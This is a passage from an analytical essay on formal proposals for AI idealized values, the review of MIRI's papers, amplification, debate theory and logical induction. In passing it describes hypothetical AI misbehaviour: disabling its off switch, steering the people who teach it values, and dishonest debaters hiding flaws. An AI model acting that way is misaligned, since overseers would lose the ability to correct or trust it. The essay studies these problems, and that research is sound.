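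None of the five papers concerned idealized values. They belonged to what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which is about how an agent should reason, not what it should want. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. The fifth dealt with how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself. The review is still relevant because the work, like the proposals, was formal, came from outside academia, and could be judged by few people. Some of the same people were also involved, since Kosoy had written one of the papers and Christiano was one of the judges.

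Four technical advisers to the funder (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up four of the papers, with two advisers reading each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers. The remaining result, on "logical induction", was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it, after hearing it in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safety. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

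Open Philanthropy's advisers judged MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. By one summary of their views, the work as a whole was about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years, and a supervised student would have done substantially more. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda and, much more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

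Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead. It gave that much partly because it doubted its own assessment. It also valued supporting some researchers who thought differently from everyone else, and its advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved support for describing the problem of aligning an AI's values early and in detail.

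### What MIRI predicted

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. Nate Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, published the forecasts afterwards. Soares, who was then MIRI's executive director, gave probabilities that an external reviewer would call each paper bad, "meh" or good:

| Subject of the paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Result |
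|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference in a theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% | Reviewer found it technically impressive |
| Kosoy's theory of approximation | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| Probabilities that respect logical relations | 20% | 60% | 20% | Little enthusiasm |
| Probabilities that respect observed patterns | 35% | 57% | 8% | One reviewer doubted the proofs, and another thought it added very little |

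The forecasts were reasonably good, apart from the one about the theorem prover. But MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time for discussion. If that was true, the reviews were weak evidence of whether it had. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made substantial progress and 95% of the time if it had not. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should lower the probability of progress only from 50% to about 46% after an unfavorable review. The argument is convenient for MIRI, since it could be used to discount any unfavorable review, but it isn't obviously false. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having.

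This reflected a disagreement about standards. In comments that Soares included, Yudkowsky held that techniques usable in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they could have found these cores themselves. On this view, a difficult proof is often a sign that researchers are still confused. Soares agreed with reviewers that the last two papers in the table were not compelling individually, but he found it interesting that the obvious methods in the two papers were hard to combine. Reviewers reading one paper at a time were unlikely to see this.

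Soares also traced the dispute over relevance to questions that the papers did not address. One adviser expected real AI systems to reason by rules of thumb, and therefore to be unaffected by the paradoxes of formal logic. Soares replied that rules of thumb that approximate an unworkable ideal probably won't work well either. He thought the deeper disagreement was about how hard it is to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about whether basic research can change which kind of AI is built first.

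The reviewers could settle whether a proof was complete. Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the paper on observed patterns incorrect, apart from typos. One reviewer found several problems in its proofs, including in the lemma that supports the main theorem, and judged that the proofs did not establish the results as written but could probably be repaired with considerable effort. One problem was that the proof put a random quantity into an inequality that holds only for numbers fixed in advance. For example, a gambler may have at most a 5% chance of winning $100 or more by luck. If the $100 is replaced with whatever amount the gambler turns out to win, the chance of winning at least that amount is 100%, so the 5% limit can't apply.

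Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". A colleague, Jessica Taylor, published clarifications on two of the reviewer's other points, about what certain quantities in the proof depend on, and MIRI added them to the paper. Soares's reply does not mention the misused inequality, for which the reviewer had already suggested a fix. The reviewer and MIRI agreed on what a valid proof requires, so they could agree about this proof in a few paragraphs, while 100 hours of study had not led to agreement about whether the research mattered.

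### The change in 2017

The following year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half its budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, because it had by then made several others in the area.

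The larger grant did not reflect agreement among the experts. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left the funder skeptical of MIRI's research, but the case that the work had some real chance of being extremely valuable had grown stronger. Open Philanthropy later added $2.65 million over two years and described the pros and cons in much the same terms. A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a large benefit, so the size of a grant is a poor measure of how many experts believe in the work. It is also uncomfortable that one enthusiastic reviewer could make so much difference, since that person could easily have been too busy to read the work.

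It is hard to say how much weight the remaining skepticism deserves. A member of the funder's staff gave mature work of this kind about a 10% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI, partly because so few AI researchers advocated it. MIRI's work on decision theory also had few advocates in its field, but the same person was fairly sure it was a significant advance, largely because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously said so. Social distance and poor communication seemed to explain its lack of support. No similar group of outsiders had studied the work on agent design closely and been convinced by it, and the advisers, who knew it well, were mostly doubtful. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic, which may be because he understood them better or simply because of the interests that had drawn him to them.

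None of these verdicts carries over directly to idealized values, because a theory of how to reason about the digits of π could succeed or fail without affecting any definition of what Fred would want. Nobody seems to have commissioned a comparable review of CEV or its successors, and it would be hard to find reviewers who understood all six proposals and had not written any of them.

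## Usefulness to other research

Few people could review all six proposals, but researchers who have no interest in defining idealized values can still show that the work was useful by building on it. The test is how much the proposals have helped with problems other than defining such values. Anyone can apply it without knowing the right values, but it is too easy to pass, because almost anything can inspire somebody, whether or not it is progress in its own field. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that a daydream of a snake seizing its own tail suggested the ring structure of benzene to him.

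Claims of influence therefore need grading, and there are three grades of evidence:

1. Later authors credit the work.
2. Later authors use its formal content, so that a mistake in it would be a mistake in theirs.
3. The later work would probably not have come as soon without it.

Credit is weak evidence that earlier work was useful, because authors can give it out of politeness or omit it for lack of space. Readers can check whether a later argument depends on the earlier work's formal content by removing that content and seeing whether the argument still holds. Any claim that the earlier work made the later work come sooner is a guess about what would otherwise have happened, based on the researchers' own accounts and how close anyone else was to the same idea. Kekulé credited a daydream that may have helped him reach his idea sooner, although no chemist has used the daydream's content.

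### From one simulated person to many copies

The strongest candidate for usefulness to other research is a line of work that starts with Christiano's 2012 formalization, in which a simulated person writes down the goal, and ends with AI systems debating each other before a human judge. When Christiano turned to controlling AI systems, he still relied on the judgment of a person with extra help. He proposed an agent that takes the actions its overseer would approve of, where the overseer can use the agent's help to decide what to approve.

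In January 2016 Christiano published a new definition, which he posted again as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and knew of no better way to specify a person's enlightened judgment precisely.

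Like the 2012 definition, HCH describes a person with unusual resources instead of stating rules for good reasoning. But the person in the earlier definition had vast computing power, whereas Hugh has copies of himself. Christiano also dropped the record of behavior, the simplest program that reproduces it and, most importantly, the utility function. HCH answers any question someone asks, including what the world should be like.

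HCH is less definite than its predecessor in one respect. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* pointed out that many different machines might fit the description, some of them weird. Suppose Hugh answers a yes-or-no question by putting it to the machine and repeating the reply. Either answer would then satisfy the definition. Starting with a Hugh who has no machine and adding one layer of copies at a time would remove the ambiguity, but someone would have to choose the number of layers.

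### Turning the copies into a training method

Nobody can run HCH, but developers can train a system to resemble it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method called iterated amplification. A person H answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of an AI system X, and combining the replies. The developers then train X to predict the answers that H and the copies produce together. As X improves, these answers improve too, which gives X better answers to learn from. If all goes well, X eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

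In one example from Christiano and colleagues, H, the human expert, compares two designs for a transit system. H might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, and each of those questions splits into smaller ones. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hoped X, the model being trained, would learn these judgments along with the facts.

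Iterated amplification keeps little else from the work on idealized values. The 2012 formalization gave an AI an exact goal to maximize, but here nobody writes down a goal, because it is implicit in how the human expert splits questions and combines answers. Christiano and colleagues also presented the method as a way to avoid inferring people's goals from their behavior.

The experiments also left out the person. A hand-written program took H's place, and X learned five toy tasks, such as finding where a card ends up after 20 repetitions of the same shuffle. The program splits that question into two questions about 10 repetitions. Amplification was at worst modestly slower to learn the tasks than ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and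 colleagues acknowledged that the experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real questions.

Their paper cites neither HCH nor the 2012 definition. It describes Expert Iteration, a method in which a game-playing program learns from its own search, as very closely related. But a month later Christiano included HCH in a series of posts titled "Iterated Amplification", and the team of copies is recognizably HCH. Amplification is also mathematically connected to HCH. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), developers train a model M to imitate Amp(M), which stands for a person answering questions with access to M. A perfect imitation would satisfy M = Amp(M), the condition that defines HCH. Many of the 11 proposals build on amplification.

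### From amplification to debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems each try to win an argument before a human judge. They wrote that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", which is direct evidence that amplification influenced their proposal. The debate paper came out five months before the amplification paper, but the work on amplification was already under way.

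In both amplification and debate, a person checks small pieces of an argument that is too large to read in full. Amplification uses cooperating copies of the person to work through the pieces, while debate uses an opponent with a motive to find the weakest one. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters expect to be decisive, not the whole case for either place. The judge is an ordinary person, or a model trained to predict that person's verdicts, and debate needs neither copies of the judge nor an ideal judge.

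Their main theorem replaces the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time. Working alone, H can solve only problems in P. If one debater offers a solution for H to check, H can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Now let the debaters alternate for a polynomial number of statements. Alice can win on question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

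This means she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob says in x₁, she has a reply x₂, and so on until H accepts. With optimal play, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, there are 168 prime numbers up to 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 169. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those figures is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge has to do some addition and test one number instead of a thousand.

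The proof takes a few lines because it applies a textbook description of PSPACE. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no errors. Whether debate works with people depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues considered an empirical question. In their one small experiment, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier and raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Neither the theorem nor the experiment draws on the 2012 definition, and the paper does not cite it.

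### Debate theory in 2025 and 2026

Researchers found in 2020 that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent knows there is a flaw but cannot find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, Alice, makes subclaims, and the other, Bob, only has to estimate how probable each one is. Alice then chooses an estimate to challenge as too high or too low. The method is useful only if small errors in the estimates do not overturn the conclusion, but an honest Bob can defeat a false argument even without this condition.

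Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) solved the same class of problems with a simpler protocol and stronger guarantees in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 must fail, and Bob has about one chance in four of catching her by checking one at random. If she says only 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is this sensitive to small errors.

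Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is about 4 for the 66 papers. If the debaters have to break claims down through d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and d = 3 this is 1/64, so 300 repetitions would expose a false claim about 99% of the time. Checking everything could mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, claims. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can query human judgment but not inspect how it works.

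Others have reduced the judge's work or removed one of the debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of queries a judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that two AI systems would be equally capable and that one would be truthful. They show that a judge can check a single system's work if a small fraction of wrong human judgments would not change the result, or if the answers the work relies on follow a simple algebraic pattern.

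Most of this theory starts with a function that returns a human judgment, 0 or 1, for each question. It shows how to extend those judgments efficiently to harder questions, but not whether Fred should judge as he is now or after he has learned more and outgrown his hatred. The 2012 definition was an attempt to specify the better judge, which debate theory does not include. Christiano's stated aim also became more modest. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described alignment as an AI trying to do what you want it to do.

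### How strong the chain is

| Link | Credit | Formal content used | Sooner because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 definition to HCH | Loose, by the same author | Similar form, different mathematics | Probably |
| HCH to amplification | In Christiano's series, not in the paper | Recursion through copies | Probably |
| Amplification to debate | Explicit | Recursion, turned into a game | Very probably |
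| 2018 debate paper to recent debate theory | Explicit | The model of debaters and judge | Almost certainly |
| 2012 definition to debate, directly | None | None | Possibly |

The evidence gets stronger toward the end of the chain, where idealized values matter least. Suppose the first three links have an 80%, 70% and 90% chance, respectively, of having sped up the next piece of work. If these are independent, the chance that the 2012 definition brought debate forward is only about 50%.

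Christiano's involvement in every step up to 2018 makes the chain harder to interpret. Someone inclined to define hard things by imagining people with extra help might have arrived at amplification without writing about idealized values. Expert Iteration also already supplied much of the training method, but it lacked a way to define a task by how a person splits it up. The earlier definitions most plausibly helped with that. If they did, they promoted progress, in Dellsén's terms, without being an instance of it.

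### Other candidates

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought CEV to a much larger audience and discussed it as a leading example of indirect normativity. The reading list in the EA Forum's entry on the subject includes both the book and Christiano's 2012 definition. Bostrom credited Yudkowsky, but CEV had no formal content to borrow, and the book discusses the same problem CEV addressed, how to choose a goal for a superintelligence. Two papers on other problems cite the book for its warnings. Christiano and colleagues cite it on the danger of AI systems pursuing a proxy for what we want, and Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) cites it on the danger of mistakes when programmers write values directly into an AI.

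PreDCA's link to infra-Bayesian physicalism is weak evidence that defining values helps other research, because Kosoy and Appel published that general theory of agents first and PreDCA then used it to define values. The wish to define values may still have given people a reason to develop such theories. One researcher argued that even indirect normativity needs a theory of agents that are part of the physical world, because someone has to find a utility function in that world. But the later papers on how infra-Bayesian agents learn do not depend on PreDCA. PreDCA did inspire QACI, but QACI is another attempt to define values.

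Some recent papers discuss idealized values mainly to reject them. Kazeev and Phan contrast their standard of accuracy and competence with CEV, but they could have made nearly the same argument against any goal that depends entirely on what people want. Laukkonen and colleagues also reject a single ideal, but their list of methods that might help AI systems support human flourishing includes debate, which they can use without accepting anything about ideal reflection.

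### Yudkowsky's standard

Theorems and citations may be too much to expect of a young field. Yudkowsky proposed another standard in comments written before the 2016 review of MIRI's papers, which Soares published. He wrote that "progress in modern AI safety mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity". He thought most of the benefit comes from posing problems clearly enough for others to see that they are open. Methods that work in real systems might come much later.

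His example is utility indifference, which means making an AI neutral about being switched off. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 10 units of value if it keeps running and 2 if someone switches it off. It then has a reason to disable the switch. Its programmers can make it neutral by adding exactly 8 to the value of being switched off, but if they add 20, it has a reason to press the switch itself.

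Yudkowsky said that Armstrong's original proposal for making an AI not care whether its off switch is pressed "completely failed to work". One difficulty is that such an AI has no reason to keep the switch working, so it might dismantle it to save material. Yudkowsky still counted the proposal as a lot of progress. People had previously joked that holding the off switch might be dangerous, but after the proposal a student could see what a solution had to do and why the obvious one was not enough.

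Armstrong developed the idea further in *Motivated Value Selection*. An AI that learns its values from people may have a motive to influence what they teach it. For example, if it already has the goal of building roads, it might consult only people who like roads. The paper sets out when this problem arises for some types of agents and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. A failed proposal thus contributed to a formal result about a different problem, though the same researcher again made the connection.

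This standard suits Yudkowsky's own organization, because someone can meet it without solving anything. But he did not invent it to excuse the papers under review. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said his next task was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible. The standard would be stricter if it also required that other people take up a problem and be able to tell when they have solved it.

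### The problems that the proposals posed

CEV does poorly by this standard. It explained why a fixed list of values is dangerous, but gave no way to recognize a correct account of how to improve a person. Even its basic idea remained hard to communicate. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* omits CEV because many readers struggle to see such indirect plans as anything more than another competing political position.

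Christiano posed clearer problems. In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), he pointed out that the simplest program reproducing a person's behavior might describe the entire universe and reveal nothing about the person in particular. His 2012 definition prompted similar objections. One reader worried that the AI might influence the simulated person to write a goal that was easy to achieve. Another noted that the AI might consume enormous resources to work out what the person would write. A third suggested that the simulated person accept no input from the AI. People could discuss such repairs because the definition specified what the AI would compute.

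Some problems in these discussions were not specific to idealized values. For example, a distant agent might blackmail an AI by threatening something the AI wants to prevent. A participant in *An argument against indirect normativity* observed that this could happen to many kinds of AI, whether or not their goals were indirect, so the proposals deserve little credit for raising this problem.

The people who took up the problems mostly worked on defining values themselves. PreDCA is meant to rule out hostile simulations, and QACI is meant to locate a particular person's files in the physical world. Another researcher noted that CEV and similar proposals lacked a definition of values, and defined them as mental representations that encode the brain's estimates of reward.

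After researchers posed the problem of hidden flaws in debates in 2020, a wider group took it up. By 2026, theorists at several universities and a major AI company had published successive protocols, with proofs of which cases each one covered. The proposals for idealized values have produced nothing comparable on how to improve a person's values, and two theorists who tried to solve that problem would have no agreed way to tell which of them had succeeded.

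## Whether the field lacked feedback, ideas or people

Two decades of work on idealized values have produced six main proposals, none of them finished, and very few theorems. Three obvious possible explanations are that researchers lacked feedback (a quick and reliable way to learn that a piece of work was wrong), that they lacked ideas, and that there were too few of them.

These explanations predict different patterns of work. If the field lacked feedback, we would expect rival proposals to accumulate and researchers to seldom refute, revise or withdraw them. If it lacked ideas, we would expect each new author to meet the same obstacles as the last and get no further past them. If it lacked people, we would expect little work and long gaps between publications. But one shortage can cause another. Researchers who can't tell whether last year's work was any good may move to a subject where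 they can, so a lack of feedback can look like a lack of people.

### What the record shows

| Proposal | Author | Years since the previous one | What the author did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV (2004) | Yudkowsky | – | Kept the idea, having called the paper obsolete in its own text |
| Formalization (2012) | Christiano | 8 | Moved on to other methods |
| Synthesis (2019) | Armstrong | 7 | Left it as a draft |
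| MetaEthical.AI (2019) | Ku | 0 | Planned to rank lotteries instead of outcomes |
| PreDCA (2022) | Kosoy | 3 | Renamed it and proposed repairs to a conjecture |
| QACI (2023) | Leake and Persson | 1 | Made few visible changes |

The dates of the proposals suggest that the field lacked people. Seven people wrote the six proposals, and only Leake and Persson wrote one together. In the fifteen years after Yudkowsky's paper, Christiano's formalization was the only other proposal, and no new one seems to have appeared since 2023. Funding went mostly to related work. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI, but the papers it reviewed were not about idealized values, and Kosoy's team works on a much broader agenda. Orthogonal may be the only organization whose central project was one of the six proposals. Newcomers have also pursued other approaches. Laukkonen and colleagues describe CEV as a historical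 precursor of their own work but do not assume that human flourishing has a coherent end point to extrapolate to.

A shortage of people can't be the whole explanation, though. Moral philosophers have studied ideal advisors for over a century, in far greater numbers, and have no agreed account of good reflection either. The comparison is imperfect because they were not trying to write formal definitions, but it suggests hiring fifty more people would not have been enough.

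The revisions suggest a shortage of feedback. Nobody seems to have refuted any of the six proposals as a whole, and no author has withdrawn one because of an objection. The authors responded when someone refuted an exact statement, as Ku and Kosoy did in the discussions of their proposals. Both were evidently willing to change their minds, but most of what they and the other authors had written was too imprecise to refute.

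The evidence for a shortage of ideas is mixed. The same obstacles recur. Yudkowsky, Ku, Kosoy, and Leake and Persson all needed a rule for combining conflicting values, and none settled on one that avoids the known difficulties. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that, because human values are plural, no consistent formal object can represent them completely, and that AI systems need values they can keep revising. Yudkowsky had proposed CEV 21 years earlier partly because of the danger of fixing values in advance.

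The field still produced new ideas about old obstacles. Several authors worried that something hostile might supply the AI's goal in place of a person, and Kosoy's test for hostile precursors and Leake and Persson's expensive signatures are different and fairly inventive answers. The field seems to have lacked ideas mainly about how to say which kinds of reflection are good. Most of the later authors avoided that question by leaving it to a person. Orthogonal did so deliberately, because it thought questions like "what is the shape of human values?" caused confusion.

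### Research that only argument can judge

The strongest case that feedback was the main shortage comes from two recent discussions of how to automate alignment research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement has improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting or a hypothesis fits the data, but experiments and formal methods constrain the answers. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about the work. Carlsmith's main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences.

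Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people judge the result, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. The timing of the check also matters. A forecast about 2050 has a correct answer, but it will come too late for anyone who must act on the forecast now.

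Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because people have long been good at telling whether a proof is correct. Yet one of his examples of conceptual research is *Logical Induction*, a paper full of theorems. Both classifications make sense if they apply to individual claims instead of whole papers. Any competent mathematician can check whether the theorems follow from the definitions, but deciding whether the definitions capture good reasoning takes argument. Similarly, a reader could refute Kosoy's conjecture with a short argument, but nobody can prove or disprove that PreDCA would give Fred what he really wants. Most claims in the literature on idealized values are like the one about PreDCA.

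Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) similarly distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. People may still judge a fuzzy task well even though it has no such criteria. For example, nobody can fully define what a bus looks like, but nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic errors.

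Expert judgment has often gone wrong in this way. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without good evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on later work to correct its mistakes, because a mistake might come to light only after someone had released a dangerous AI. They write that at any given moment the published research could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and no one could tell which. A definition of idealized values is an extreme case, since the only full test would be to give it to a very powerful AI and see what happened.

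Another researcher has compared alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Doctors could not collect data on the disease or test a drug, but they could study similar diseases if they were careful about the differences. For idealized values, the similar cases include deliberative polls and simulated reflection, which may resemble ideal reflection only loosely.

It may be possible to create some feedback artificially. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to test whether people can find them with the help of AI. Researchers could likewise plant a fatal flaw in a copy of Ku's definition of idealized values. If two of twenty careful readers found it, the researchers could estimate how often a serious search succeeds. Nobody knows that rate yet, so nobody knows how much it means that a proposal has survived for ten years. The estimate would probably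 be too high, because researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they know how to recognize.

### Proof as a substitute for experiment

The main reply to the argument that the field stalled for lack of experiments is that mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists rarely do experiments, yet their subjects advance. Others can find the errors in a proof without anyone building a dangerous machine. If this counts as feedback, the lack of experiments does not explain why the field has produced so few results.

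Theoretical computer scientists are particularly good at learning about things they can't test. They often show that a problem is hard by proving that an easier version of it is hard. Armstrong and Mindermann reasoned this way when they gave their AI complete knowledge of a person's behavior. Similarly, a proof that no acceptable idealization procedure exists for one person with stable values would rule one out for eight billion people whose values keep changing.

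Proof can also settle disputes between researchers without waiting for an experiment or relying on anyone's judgment. A reviewer of one of MIRI's 2016 papers asked why it did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper already described an environment in which this method fails. If a coin comes up heads, the method eventually becomes almost certain of one prediction merely because of that toss. The obvious repair, making old results count for less, also fails.

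This reply is correct about theorems, but a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from definitions and assumptions. The work on logical uncertainty suggests that researchers can sometimes also learn from proofs that a definition is good.

### How logical induction came about

Ordinary probability theory assumes that people know every logical consequence of what they know. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. In probability theory, a consequence cannot be less probable than the statement it follows from, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. But people who have not calculated the digit would give this a probability of 10%.

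MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Soares and Benya Fallenstein stating that no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed. Work on this problem had the same sponsor as some of the early work on idealized values, and the problem was vague in a similar way. MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has sections on logical uncertainty and on how to specify values. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) identified a major obstacle that also applies to idealized values: "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution".

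Researchers responded by listing properties a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen, some of which philosophers and statisticians had proposed in the 1950s and 1960s. For example, the reasoner's probabilities should be computable, respect known relationships between statements, and follow observed frequencies when nothing better is available.

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (April 2016) reported that researchers could achieve two of these properties separately. One algorithm learned logical relationships. For example, if a program can't output both an odd and an even number, the algorithm eventually assigns those two outcomes probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before it can run the program. The other algorithm learned frequencies, such as how often 7 appears in the digits of π. But the methods were so different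 that neither helped with the other's problem, and combining them looked difficult. This gave the researchers the precise question of whether one algorithm could do both.

Attempts to answer it led within months to logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices. If a reasoner gives a statement a probability of 60%, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 60 cents. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. It exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

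Simple trades show why this one condition covers both properties. Suppose the reasoner assigns 60% probability to "this program outputs an odd number" and 60% to "this program outputs an even number". A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the trader is guaranteed a profit of at least 20 cents. If the reasoner keeps assigning 50% to statements that a distant digit of π is a 7, a trader who sells shares in those statements makes an average of 40 cents on each. A reasoner that no trader can exploit must eventually stop making both kinds of mistake.

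The same kind of argument proves that the probabilities converge. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60. Its total profit would grow by 20 cents per cycle without limit, and it would never be down more than 40 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computable logical inductor exists. For any trader, they can find prices at which it would not trade. They combine a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and set each day's prices so that it cannot profit. They designed the algorithm to have only two of the seventeen properties, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. This is evidence for the definition, since a badly chosen condition would be unlikely to imply so many properties that people had wanted for other reasons.

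In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences that had attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that it had no computable approximation, so it failed the first requirement on the list. One of the seventeen properties is that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a general rule should approach certainty that the rule is true. No computable method can have this property if its beliefs also become fully consistent in the limit, so Garrabrant and colleagues gave it up.

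Their algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that how it updates beliefs is not very transparent. Open Philanthropy's advisers mostly continued to doubt that such work would make AI safer. But the work at least partly solved a problem that had no agreed criterion for success.

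The comparison weakens the case that the field mainly lacked people. The two partial results and *Logical Induction* had seven authors between them, the same number as the six proposals for idealized values. Most of the seven worked at MIRI at the same time and on the same problem, while the six proposals were spread over 19 years and were mostly separate designs. A few people may be enough if they can build on one another's results, which is easier if they agree about which results they want.

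### Why idealized values had no such list

Nobody seems to have drawn up a comparable list for idealized values and tested the proposals against it. Starting one with properties such as stability under small errors would not have been hard, and philosophers' objections to ideal advisors could have supplied several more.

People would have disagreed about which criteria to include, but researchers on logical uncertainty made a list despite their disagreements. It included the requirement that a reasoner who knows something should also know that she knows it, though Garrabrant and colleagues were not sure this was desirable. It also included properties that no algorithm could have together, and part of its purpose was to find such conflicts.

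A better explanation is that predictions about logical facts can eventually be checked. A computer can eventually calculate the 87,653rd digit of π. The theory of logical induction assumes a slow process that keeps proving theorems, and the reasoner tries to predict them before they are proved. Even before anyone calculates a digit, everyone agrees on what would make a prediction of it right. No similar process reveals what Fred would value after ideal reflection.

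Suppose researchers tried to copy the market anyway. They might create shares that pay $1 if Fred, after ten more years of thought, prefers leaving the Earth as a garden to spreading to the stars. A trader could then profit from any predictable change in his views, so unexploitable prices would satisfy something like London and Mohseni's assumption that Fred's present rating of an option equals the rating he expects to give it later. This would be a real constraint, and someone could probably prove theorems about it.

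But like their theorem, this market would not distinguish a preference Fred reached by reflection from one caused by a drug, because it pays out on what he prefers after ten years, however he came to prefer it. The market for logical statements doesn't have this problem, because a sound proof can't make a false statement true. To exclude the drug, the researchers would need a rule about which changes of mind count, and that rule is the missing part of CEV. Proof can show what follows from such a rule and which rules conflict, but it can't establish which rule is right the way calculation establishes a digit.

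Researchers should have listed the properties they wanted a specification to have, even though no correct answer would later become available to check proposals against. With a list, they could have learned which properties conflict, which follow from others and which proposals have none of them. This would not have shown which procedure is right, but it would have given the field more feedback than it got.

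### What cheap proofs reveal

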